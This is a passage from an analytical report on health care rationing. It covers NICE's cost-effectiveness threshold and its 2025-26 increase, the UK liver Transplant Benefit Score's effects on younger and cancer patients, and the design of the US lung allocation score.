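| Martin and colleagues | £5,000 to £10,000 | 6 to 12 |

All four figures are below £20,000, but they aren't independent, because the same researchers produced them using much of the same approach. The two Claxton figures are for the same year but differ by almost 30 percent.

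The weakest step is probably the one from deaths to QALYs. Death records contain little about what money achieves in mental health care or physiotherapy, so the estimate relies on an assumed relationship between preventing deaths and improving lives. The assumption about what drives differences in spending is also hard to test. Finally, the estimate measures the effect of a general change in spending, whereas a hospital that has to pay for a new drug may make unusual cuts.

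A health board might pay for a new drug without cutting anything. *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*, a qualitative study from Wales, questions whether local budgets are fixed and fully spent, and whether services are so efficient that a new treatment must displace an old one. If a board can pay for a drug by reducing waste, patients don't lose other care, as the calculation assumes they will. But the drug still has an opportunity cost, because the board could have spent those savings on something else.

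These objections make £13,000 a poor choice for a precise threshold, but they give little support to £30,000, which nobody derived from displaced care. *Caveat emptor NICE* goes further and describes NICE's use of cost-effectiveness as biased, inefficient and inequitable.

### Did new drugs do more harm than good?

In December 2024, Huseyin Naci and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* that applied this reasoning to the drugs NICE had recommended between 2000 and 2020. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Approval of new NHS drugs results in population health ‘trade-offs’* reports that about 19.8 million patients received them, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The researchers estimated that the drugs added 3.75 million QALYs but that the same money could have produced 5 million if spent on existing services, a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs.

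Dividing the £75.1 billion by each total shows where the result comes from. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, and the study in effect assumes that other NHS care costs about £15,000. Changing only that second figure gives:

| Cost per QALY of other NHS care | QALYs displaced | Net effect of the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7.5 million | −3.8 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.3 million |
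| £20,000 | 3.8 million | About zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.2 million |

The finding therefore depends on the estimates of what a QALY costs elsewhere in the NHS. If they are too low by a third, the drugs roughly broke even. LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (2024), a summary from the researchers' own university, attributes the loss to NICE's threshold range. That is fair if £15,000 per QALY is about right, because NICE was then routinely approving drugs that cost more per QALY than other NHS care.

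The ABPI replied that companies repay some of this money under the cap on branded medicines, and that England had fallen from first to ninth in Europe for the availability of new medicines. Availability doesn't show whether the drugs were worth their cost. The repayments are more relevant because they reduce what the NHS pays, but to break even at £15,000 per QALY, the drugs would have to cost about £19 billion (a quarter) less than the study estimated.

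### The trade deal and the new range

Drug companies wanted a much higher threshold. The ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* called for £40,000 to £50,000, then rising with inflation. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed threshold, which would be a strong argument for raising it if £20,000 to £30,000 had been the right range in 2004. If that range was too high, some of the reduction brought the threshold closer to the right level.

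On 1 December 2025 the government announced a deal with the United States. British medicines would enter the US without tariffs, and the NHS would spend more on new drugs, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE confirmed the new range the same day. The bottom of the range rose by 25 percent, which some reports gave as the overall increase, and the top rose by 17 percent.

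Ministers did not yet have the power to order this. The rest of the process took four months:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | The government opens a consultation on giving ministers the power |
| 13 January 2026 | The consultation closes |
| 3 March | The government publishes its response and lays the regulations before Parliament |
| 24 March | The regulations take effect |
| April | NICE changes its manual, and committees start using the new range |

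The consultation's three multiple-choice questions covered how far the power should reach and whether NICE should still have to consult on the resulting changes to its procedures, but not whether £25,000 to £35,000 was the right range. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) counts 203 responses and reports that 57 percent disagreed with limiting the power to the standard threshold. This figure combines people with opposite views, since many of them didn't want ministers to have the power at all, while some businesses wanted it to cover more of NICE's methods. Opposition to dropping the duty to consult was clearer, at 155 of the 203 responses, but the government still dropped it.

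The power covers NICE's ordinary technology appraisals and its program for very rare diseases, but the government has raised the threshold only for ordinary appraisals. NICE says the change does not reopen past refusals, although a company with significant new evidence can request a new appraisal. NICE had proposed applying the increase to all its guidance, including clinical guidelines and most medical devices and digital products, but the government had not yet decided on these when the new range took effect.

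A drawback of this split is that a drug costing £33,000 per QALY can now pass, while a rehabilitation program with the same cost per QALY still fails if NICE assesses it in a guideline. Under the old range, both would normally have been too expensive. The OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* argues that the threshold should be the same for all health technologies.

### More approvals or higher prices?

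NICE (2025) forecast that the change would let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year. It was already recommending 91 percent of those it evaluated, around 70 a year, which left six or seven refusals. The forecast therefore implies that NICE would approve about half or more of those it would have refused, unless some of the extra approvals come from companies that would otherwise have withdrawn from the process.

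The increase also affects drugs that NICE would have approved anyway, because companies can price up to the limit. If a treatment adds 2 QALYs, its manufacturer can charge up to £60,000 more than current care costs when the limit is £30,000 per QALY, and up to £70,000 more when it is £35,000. The patients treated gain the same 2 QALYs, but at Claxton's figure other patients lose 5.4 QALYs instead of 4.6. Sally Gainsbury, an analyst at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the increase would not benefit the population as a whole and would "just make healthcare more expensive".

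It is unclear how much companies will raise their prices, though competition between similar drugs should hold some of them down. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion between 2025/26 and 2028/29, not all of it because of the threshold. The department said the extra money would come from the budget increase it had already received, so it could have gone to other care.

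*Access* (2026), a report by the industry body ABPI, counts nine treatments approved in the first three months of the new range that would otherwise have been unavailable. That is already more than NICE expected in a year, but NICE may have held some of them for the new range, since it had been pausing decisions that the increase might change. In November, the ABPI estimated that the change could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

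These figures are hard to check. A treatment counts as extra only if its manufacturer would have refused to lower the price enough to meet the old limit, and the prices are confidential. A count of approvals also leaves out the patients who lose other care.

### Setting the number and using it

The new power lets ministers set the range, but they can't tell NICE to approve a particular drug. Committees still decide which evidence to believe and where in the range a treatment's limit should be. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* explains that under NICE's older guidance, a treatment costing less than £20,000 per QALY generally counted as cost-effective, and a committee needed reasons beyond cost-effectiveness to accept one costing between £20,000 and £30,000.

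Committees can therefore offset much of a change in the range, or add to it. In the earlier example of a one-off cure, the lower discount rate cut the cost per QALY by £14,000, nearly three times the £5,000 that ministers added to the range. The exa-cel committee allowed a limit of £35,000 because of health inequality. That is now the top of the standard range, so a similar treatment would need a limit of about £40,000 to keep the same advantage.

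During the transition, if a company said the new range could change a refusal, NICE paused the appraisal and planned to add £5,000 to the committee's chosen limit without asking the committee to reconsider. This kept the committee's view of how the treatment compared with others. But if a committee had chosen £20,000 because it distrusted the evidence, its limit would rise to £25,000 on the same evidence.

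NICE also said that committees would still consider the opportunity cost of a recommendation, "albeit at a higher value". A minister can tell NICE to pay more for a QALY, but this doesn't change how much health the NHS could produce with the money. If £60,000 could produce 4.6 QALYs in March 2026, it could still produce about 4.6 in April.

### Should ministers decide?

The government argues that the threshold determines how much public money goes to new medicines, which is a political choice. NICE's legal duties concern health and social care, so its board had no basis to consider exports or investment. Ministers can consider both, and they are accountable to voters. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive, agreed that in a tax-funded service "it is right that government decides on the level of health spend". The OHE also thinks elected representatives should arguably set the threshold,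 since it ought to reflect public priorities beyond health.

This argument is strongest for the size of the budget, which ministers already set. Once the budget is fixed, what the NHS gives up for a QALY is a matter of fact, however hard it is to measure. A government may still decide to sacrifice some health for exports. But a single threshold doesn't show how much of it is an estimate of displaced care and how much is support for industry. Publishing the two separately would let voters see how many QALYs the trade deal sacrifices.

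Critics mostly worry about political interference. Manufacturers and foreign governments can lobby a minister, but the anonymous patients who lose care cannot. Trade is also hard to justify as a reason under Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition. Someone whose operation is delayed could accept that another patient needed the money more, but it is harder to see why they should accept a lower tariff as a reason, unless the economic benefits eventually pay for care.

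The alternative is to change the threshold only on published evidence and after consultation. Claxton asked for a full impact assessment so that Parliament could judge the deal. The Department of Health and Social Care had assessed the regulations but put no figure on their costs or benefits, because these would arise only when the government used the power the regulations created. By then the government had already announced how it would use that power. The OHE wants a regular process in which ministers receive evidence, hear from independent experts and state what a change is meant to achieve.

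NICE's record suggests that independence would not guarantee a threshold based on published evidence. NICE kept its range for more than a decade after Claxton's estimate, without lowering it or deriving a different one. Elected control is also compatible with published evidence, because a minister could make the final decision after a public review. The Department of Health and Social Care argued that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the government. That is a reason for NICE not to run the consultation, but the government could have consulted the public on the threshold. It promised only to engage "as appropriate" when it uses the power again.

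The limits of the power are also open to dispute. The government refused requests from industry to let ministers change the discount rate, saying that the power should cover only matters of public policy and that NICE should set its other methods independently. But the weight NICE gives to severe illness is also a social value judgment, so the same argument for democratic control could apply to it.

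Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, are challenging the regulations in court. Salud y Fármacos' *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación ilegal de poder»* (2026) quotes, in translation, Just Treatment's director accusing the government of trying to avoid parliamentary scrutiny. Ministers made the change by statutory instrument, a form of legislation that Parliament can reject but normally can't amend. According to Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026), the groups had filed their case by 3 June and were waiting for permission for a full judicial review. A judge could find the regulations unlawful but would not decide how much the NHS should pay for a QALY.

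## The UK liver allocation score and its treatment of younger patients

NICE can spend more than a year evaluating one treatment, and its committee sees the cost per QALY before deciding. UK transplant centers have only 45 minutes to respond to the offer of a donated liver, so a formula fixed in advance is used to rank patients. Since March 2018, the formula for most adults has been the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how many days of life each person on the waiting list would gain from the liver on offer.

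The designers wanted to save as much life as possible, and deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. But patients aged 60 and over typically score nearly twice as high as equally ill patients aged 25 to 49, and the score does not count any life a patient gains beyond the fifth year.

### Need, utility and benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Need puts the person likeliest to die without a transplant first. Utility favors whoever will live longest with the liver. Benefit favors whoever gains the most life from it. Each goal can pick a different person, as with these three invented patients:

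| Patient | Days alive in the next five years without a transplant | With this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 150 | 1,250 | 1,100 |
| George | 900 | 1,750 | 850 |
| Helen | 300 | 1,650 | 1,350 |

Farah has the greatest need, George would make the most use of the liver, and Helen would benefit most.

The UK chose to allocate livers by benefit. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, describes how that choice was made. In November 2013, a working unit began comparing ways to offer livers to adults. Its brief was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later, the unit recommended allocating by benefit to the Liver Advisory Group, which writes the policy. A separate internal committee approves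 the policy, and patient groups have discussed its principles at annual meetings. The unit's brief had already settled the main social value judgment, because it measured success by survival and left out quality of life.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the score's statisticians used national records to build two models. One predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocation for a separate group of patients, and ranking by the difference between the two predictions gave the best results:

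score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop at five years, or 1,826 days. The software recalculates the score for every donor, because the second prediction depends on the liver. The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor:

- Patient: age, type of liver disease, five blood tests, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen, earlier abdominal surgery, whether the patient is in the hospital, and year of joining the list. For liver cancer, the models add hepatitis C, a tumor marker, and the size and number of tumors.
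- Donor: age, cause of death, type of donation, diabetes, blood group match, and whether surgeons could split the liver between two people.

The score doesn't cover everyone. Patients who will die within days come first. The software also reserves a random 10 percent of the remaining livers for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, and ranks these patients by waiting time. The score applies only to livers donated after brain death. Livers donated after the heart has stopped, which are about twice as likely to fail, go to a nearby transplant center, whose doctors choose the recipient.

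### Equally ill, but half the score

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, calculated scores for patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The older and younger groups were equally ill by the UK's standard measure, UKELD, which relies on blood tests. The median was 56 in both. Their benefit scores were very different:

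| Median | Age 60 and over | Age 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.

Almost all of the older group's lead comes from the prediction that they would die sooner without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for the two groups, but only because the count stops at five years. Each patient still alive then counts as 1,826 days, whether they live another six months or another forty years. An average of about 1,600 days, or four years and five months, could therefore mean that 20 percent of patients die after 700 days on average and 80 percent are still alive at the end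 of year five.

Under this rule, a typical younger patient can't gain 1,336 days. Even if a transplant guaranteed survival for the full five years, the gain would be only 1,826 − 861 = 965 days.

Suppose the older patient would live 12 years after a transplant and the younger one 25. Subtracting the same waiting-list predictions gives gains of about 11.3 and 22.6 years, so the order reverses. This somewhat overstates the younger patient's lead, because some younger people would live more than five years without a transplant, and that extra time should also be subtracted. NICE would normally model both patients' whole lives and discount later years at 3.5 percent. On these invented figures, the younger patient would still gain more, about 14 discounted years compared with 9.

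A short horizon can be defended. A 65-year-old might reasonably say that five more years matter as much to her as to anyone else, and that a lifetime count would put her behind almost every 30-year-old. But the designers seem to have had a more practical reason. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme. So a gap in the data, rather than a deliberate policy, determined how much a young person's later decades would count.

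The Edinburgh study is also limited, because it modeled scores at one unit and did not follow actual offers. It found that some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, which meant they were too healthy to qualify for the list, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant liver programs did not prioritize patients by age.

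### Liver cancer and the missing deaths

In March 2023, Attia and four colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* about implausible output from the algorithm. The patient groups cite the letter when discussing the scheme's unintended effect on people with liver cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper for the Liver Advisory Group, reports that cancer patients made up 21 percent of a simulated waiting list, but the score as launched ranked them first for only 5 percent of livers.

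The cause was that the records contain almost no deaths in years three to five after patients join the list. The model has to predict survival for all five years, but the vast majority of patients have had a transplant, died or left the list within two. When no deaths are recorded, a survival curve stays flat, as if everyone who reached the end of year two were safe.

Suppose that 80 percent of cancer patients would survive two years without a transplant. If the survival curve then stays flat, they live an average of 4.2 of the next five years. If the cancer in fact steadily reduces survival to 20 percent by the end of year five, the average is 3.3 years. A transplant that raises the average to 4.4 years would then add 1.1 years, but a calculation using the flat curve would show a gain of only 0.2. The model would place these patients near the bottom of the list because it had almost no information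 about their survival after the first two years.

The same gap makes the younger Edinburgh patients' 861 days uncertain, since that prediction also depends on survival beyond year two.

The working unit's statisticians tried 14 versions of the score on 1,194 registrations from 2018/19. The first ten used real data but treated different years of past patients as the baseline. That choice, which looks like a technicality, moved cancer patients' share of the livers from 2 percent to 24 percent. The last four versions replaced the unreliable curves with ones built from published studies. This table shows four of the simulations:

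| Version | Livers for cancer patients | Deaths or removals for worsening illness | Estimated life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as launched | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Real data, earliest baseline years | 3% | 51 | 4,131 |
| Real data, latest baseline years | 23% | 42 | 3,725 |
| Recommended update | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

The unit rejected versions that gave cancer patients less than 10 percent of the livers because it considered them unfair to those patients. It also rejected versions that gave them more than their share of the list, which it considered too generous. It accepted an estimated loss of 200 life-years, or about 5 percent, compared with the original score. This was a social value judgment, and probably a sensible one given how unreliable the models were, but the unit made it in a technical paper about parameter estimates.

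The update also made the age gap wider:

| Age | Share of registrations | Share of actual transplants | Share under the recommended update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 49 | 31% | 28% | 24% |
| 50 to 59 | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 38% | 45% |

The paper attributes this to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because compared with the actual transplants, the update gave 16 more livers to cancer patients but 39 more to people aged 60 and over. Part of the difference may arise because the simulation gave nearly every liver to the top-ranked patient, while in practice surgeons can decline an offer, so the liver goes to someone else.

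### Did fewer people die waiting?

Allen and colleagues, a team of four that includes two people from the organization that runs the scheme, found that in its first two years deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Later figures come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The last two columns of this table combine deaths with removals because of worsening illness:

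| Joined the list in | Transplant within a year | Died or removed within a year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | Not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first six months) |

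The early improvement is clear, but the score doesn't explain all of it. The day the score came into use, the UK also switched from offering most of these livers by region to offering them nationally. Patients were also more likely to get a transplant in the first year. Covid then disrupted the program, and the transplant rate has not recovered. One-year deaths have still mostly stayed below the old level, which counts in the scheme's favor, but by two years the advantage has almost disappeared.

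The defense is stronger on age. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that death rates evened out across ages after the score came in. In the 2018/19 group used for the simulations, 28 of the 394 patients aged 60 and over (7 percent) died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 12 of the 376 aged 17 to 49 (3 percent). Older patients were in more danger even though they received a larger share of the livers. In the simulation of the recommended update, the numbers fell to 21 and 10, even though the younger group received fewer livers.

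That is good evidence against simply redirecting livers from older patients to younger ones. But a count of deaths leaves out what happens to people who survive a long wait. The scheme's main measure counts one such patient as a success. In the joint statement, this patient, who was 39 at transplant, describes waiting more than three years and being too ill in the second year to work or do much beyond napping on the sofa.

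### How clinicians and patients challenged the score

The committee that monitors the scheme noticed the cancer problem first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records its concern about the number of offers to these patients. The models dated from 2014, and the Liver Advisory Group had agreed to update them regularly. The group settled on new baseline years in spring 2021 and received the recommendation to replace the baseline curves that November. The updated score came into use on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme launched.

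By contrast, when an untested change was accidentally added to the liver software during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, staff removed it after eight days. Some delay in changing the baseline was reasonable, because a new baseline moves livers from one group of patients to another and is a bigger decision than repairing a software fault. But four and a half years is still a long time when people on the list die every month.

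The monitoring committee can also override the statistical models. Being in the hospital was a statistically significant predictor in the updated models for patients without cancer, but the scheme set its weight to zero in May 2023 after the committee discussed it.

The age effect took longer to get a response. By August 2023 it had reached the wider public, and agediscrimination.info was describing it as algorithmic bias, though it noted that younger patients had also waited longer before 2018. The Edinburgh study followed in May 2024. Reconstructing the scores took expertise and access to patient records, so a patient had no practical way to find out how much their age had counted against them.

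The formal review came in 2025. In April the seven patient groups asked for independent peer review of the calculation, a longer time horizon, a reassessment of the weight given to age, and the inclusion of quality of life. Within a week, 103 people had signed the request. One of the groups, PSC Support, represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.

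PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft review that September, sets out the main recommendations:

- Replace the benefit score with one that measures need, including quality of life.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Give standard extra points to patients with certain diagnoses, and bring cancer and variant syndromes into the same system.
- Publish a calculator so that people can work out their own scores.
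- Let patients appeal against their priority.

A score based only on need would not use predictions of survival after a transplant, so the five-year limit on those predictions would no longer matter. The two Edinburgh groups had the same median UKELD, so a ranking by UKELD alone would treat them alike. But if older people do die sooner than younger people with the same blood tests, some of them will die because the new score doesn't account for that difference. The review also found no validated way to measure quality of life across different liver diseases, so that part of the plan would be the hardest to carry out.

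PSC Support also complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect. It wants local doctors to keep control of livers from donors after circulatory death until the new system has proved fair, because that control has let them help patients whom the score disadvantages. However, livers from these donors are riskier for the patients who receive them.

In November 2025, statisticians were still studying the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, a co-author of both the *Lancet* letter and the Edinburgh study, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford, the organization's head of transplant statistics. Manas gave no date for a new score, and the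 policy in force since October 2025 still uses the old one.

### What the National Appeals Panel can correct

The UK already has a committee, the National Appeals Panel, for patients who don't fit the rules. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the panel's first ten years, from 2011 to 2020.

A transplant center can appeal on behalf of a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for joining the waiting list. The other six centers each have one vote, and four votes in favor are enough. The patient must have a better than even chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also either face a risk of more than 9 percent of dying from liver disease within a year or have a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Quality of life can therefore get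 someone onto the list, although it isn't part of the score used after that.

The panel works mostly by email and telephone. It decides ordinary cases within five working days, and centers have 12 hours to respond in the most urgent ones. It approved 128 of 149 appeals. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 had a transplant, and 90 percent of those were alive five years later. The results suggest that the panel was right to make exceptions for these patients, though they can't show how the patients it refused would have done.

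The panel decides only who may join the list. Once it approves someone for the ordinary list, the usual allocation rules determine their rank. The panel can't help a 30-year-old who is already on the list with a low score, and it can't change the five-year limit or the weight for age.

The review's proposed appeals on priority would fill part of this gap. They would suit a patient whose illness the blood tests understate, for example, but are much less suited to an effect on a whole age group. The panel approved about 12 adults a year. Around 950 adults join the ordinary list each year, roughly a quarter of them aged 46 or younger. If all of these younger patients appealed because of their age, the panel would hear the same argument more than 200 times a year. Each successful appeal would also move another patient down the list, and that patient would have no say in it.

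## US donor lungs: a committee's optimized weights and the board's emergency change

The UK liver score disadvantages younger patients because of a five-year cut-off that came from a gap in the data. The US score for donor lungs, by contrast, states most of its value judgments as percentages that anyone can read. A committee of volunteer clinicians and patient representatives chose the percentages using software that estimated the deaths and travel that would result from each choice. The score took effect in March 2023. In November 2025, the board above the committee declared an emergency and changed the percentages against the committee's advice.

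The committee and the board both belong to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for allocating organs. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

### How the lung score adds up

The Composite Allocation Score is a weighted sum. For each offer, a rating scale turns a fact about the candidate, such as distance from the donor hospital, into a share of the points available for it. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights, which add up to 100. Here they are with two invented candidates:

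| Part of the score | Weight | Irene | James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival: how likely the candidate is to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 60% = 15 | 40% = 10 |
| Post-transplant outcomes: expected survival over five years | 25 | 70% = 17.5 | 70% = 17.5 |
| Candidate biology: how few donors match by blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 40% = 6 | 20% = 3 |
| Patient access: 20 points for being under 18, 5 for having donated an organ | 25 | 0 | 0 |
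| Placement efficiency: how close the candidate is to the donor | 10 | 20% = 2 | 90% = 9 |
| Total | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |

Irene is sicker than James and harder to match, but she is a long flight from the donor, while James's hospital is nearby. She outscores him by one point, so she gets the offer. If only the weights changed, with the weight for placement efficiency rising and the others shrinking in proportion, James would overtake her when that weight reached about 11.3 percent.

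A child with the same medical details as James would score 59.5 and rank well above both adults. People may disagree with giving children 20 points, but they can look up the number.

### Debating outcomes before weights

OPTN committees had usually designed a policy by picking weights, running a simulation, and adjusting the weights if the results looked bad. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that operated the OPTN, reversed this order. In the method they describe in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023), people first debate the outcomes they want, and software then looks for weights that would produce them.

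The team started with a simulator that replayed lung allocation using records from 2009 to 2011. Given a set of weights, it estimated deaths, travel distances and transplant rates for different groups. Each run was slow, so the team used machine learning to predict the simulator's results for untested weights. An optimization program then searched for the weights that best met the targets. If no weights could meet them all, it returned the ones with the smallest overall miss.

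A dashboard gave users a set of weights within seconds. In one demonstration, the user asked for the fewest total deaths, a median transport distance of no more than 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for children under 12 at least as high as before. The program's weights cut expected deaths from 1,077 to 932 and met the other two targets. The program put all the weight on four attributes and none on being hard to match or having donated an organ, because the user had set no target for those patients. The team argues that outcomes are easier to debate than weights, which seems right, but an optimizer doesn't account for outcomes that nobody listed.

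The team drew a trade-off curve to help the committee choose the weight for placement efficiency. For each of several limits on median transport distance, the team found the weights that led to the fewest waiting-list deaths without wider disparities between groups than under the old policy. At the distance lungs already traveled, the best weights prevented more than 100 deaths a year compared with the old policy.

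The committee chose a placement efficiency weight of 10 percent, which was about where the curve bent. Lower weights made lungs travel farther without preventing many more deaths, while higher weights reduced travel but increased deaths at a significant rate.

Hardly anyone would want a weight of 5 percent, which means longer flights for almost no benefit. Above 10 percent, flights get shorter but more patients die, and the curve can't show how many more deaths are too many. As in an HTA appraisal, the people who made that judgment had the estimates in front of them.

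The committee also had to decide how much to help people with blood type O. They can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, although type O lungs can go to anyone. The team generated 10,000 random sets of weights and compared transplant rates across blood groups. As the biology weight increased, transplant rates rose for type O candidates and fell for everyone else, and a very large weight widened the differences between groups. The committee used this analysis to justify a fairly low weight for blood type, 5 of the 15 points for biology.

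That choice has worked poorly. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, noted in a public comment that type O candidates still wait longer than others despite a correction in September 2023. In October 2025, the committee was again preparing a plan to improve their access (OPTN, 2025 meeting summary). Part of the reason may be that the simulator used patients who had joined the list more than a decade before the score took effect.

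Overall, outcomes appear to have improved. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, another paper on the MIT method, projected about 20 percent fewer deaths on the waiting list. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports that transplant rates have risen and waiting-list deaths have fallen, with no loss of short-term survival after transplants. HRSA objects that the improvement can't be credited to the score alone, which is fair because methods of preserving lungs were also getting better.

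### Comparing patients two at a time

The OPTN also asks the transplant community how much each attribute should count. In its method, the analytic hierarchy process, people compare attributes in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone gives urgency a 3 over survival after a transplant and a 6 over distance, and gives survival a 2 over distance. Weights of 67 percent for urgency, 22 percent for survival and 11 percent for distance fit all three answers. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method usually calculates compromise weights.

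*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how this worked for a planned kidney score. Over eight weeks, 431 people compared eight attributes in 28 pairs. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65 percent of participants and patients 10 percent, and most of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives. The general public and others made up about 1 percent.

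Participants ranked medical urgency (a patient who can no longer have dialysis) first and placement efficiency last. They prioritized children and people who are very hard to match over adults whose new kidney would probably last a long time. Many of the other preferences were moderate, and the weights varied between professional groups and patients.

Larkin presents the weights from these answers in two ways, once counting every participant equally and once counting each of the six groups equally so that hospital staff would not dominate. The OPTN's kidney committee was to consider the weights alongside its own priorities and the law, then choose several options to simulate, so the answers did not directly become policy. Larkin cautions that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

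Some participants' comments point to a weakness in the method. One participant objected to comparing a child with an adult whose kidney should last, because a child's kidney would probably last too. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, make the same criticism more generally, arguing that pairwise comparison assumes all else is equal when medical facts are correlated.

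They also point out that participants have a stake in the result. Sharing organs over long distances benefits staff at small rural hospitals and hurts staff at big urban ones. Someone who wants a weight of 20 percent, and expects others to pull the average down, can ask for 40. Hospitals can also lobby for whichever measure makes their record look better, such as survival after one year or after five.

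They propose asking people which outcomes they want and letting computers find the weights. This is close to what the MIT team did with its dashboard. Surgeons and patients don't have to guess what a weight of 15 percent will do, though people with a stake in the result can exaggerate their preferences about outcomes as easily as about weights. Other researchers have tried to learn people's values for heart allocation from their choices between patients.

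The MIT team also worked with the OPTN on the kidney score. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the analytical tools behind allocation policy had advanced little since 1995, when computer simulation came into use. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency told the OPTN in 2025 to pause work on such scores, including the one for kidneys, until the OPTN had dealt with organs being allocated out of the list's order.

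### Organs allocated out of sequence

Regional organ procurement organizations (OPOs) recover organs and are supposed to offer them to hospitals in the order of the ranked list. If an organ might deteriorate before anyone accepts it, an OPO may skip ahead and offer it to several hospitals at once or give it to one that will take it. This is called allocation out of sequence. It used to be rare, but Anagnostides and colleagues cite a rise for kidneys from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023.

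About 15 percent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024, an HRSA representative told the Lung Transplantation Committee on 17 November 2025. According to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2025), the agency said that one organ in five had gone out of sequence the year before and that about 90 percent of people on the waiting list had been passed over at some point. It also said that the OPTN faced lawsuits or the threat of them, and that legal costs were taking money that should have helped patients.

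The talk of liability understates the case. When an OPO skips the list, the committee's weights don't affect who gets that organ. A patient who is passed over this way gets no public reason and has no practical way to appeal. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite evidence that these allocations tend to favor wealthier patients.

The cause of the rise is harder to establish. HRSA blamed wider geographic sharing. Compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the lung score had changed allocation greatly, and not in the West, where it had changed little. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the national registry that runs the simulations, agreed that wider sharing and skipping are associated for all organs.

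The rate of skipping for kidneys rose ninefold without any such score, which weakens the case against the lung score itself. Anagnostides and colleagues offer another explanation. Since 2021, federal officials have monitored OPOs more closely for wasting organs, which gives an OPO a reason to place an organ quickly with a hospital it knows will accept it. One committee member argued that some skipping is necessary to keep lungs from going unused.

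### The committee says no, and the board says yes

In October 2025 the board asked the committee for changes to the lung score that would reduce skipping. The committee's suggestions, listed by OPTN (2025), included carrying out stalled logistical improvements that the board had already approved and running a short-term trial of more points for placement efficiency. The board asked for a policy proposal by 20 November.

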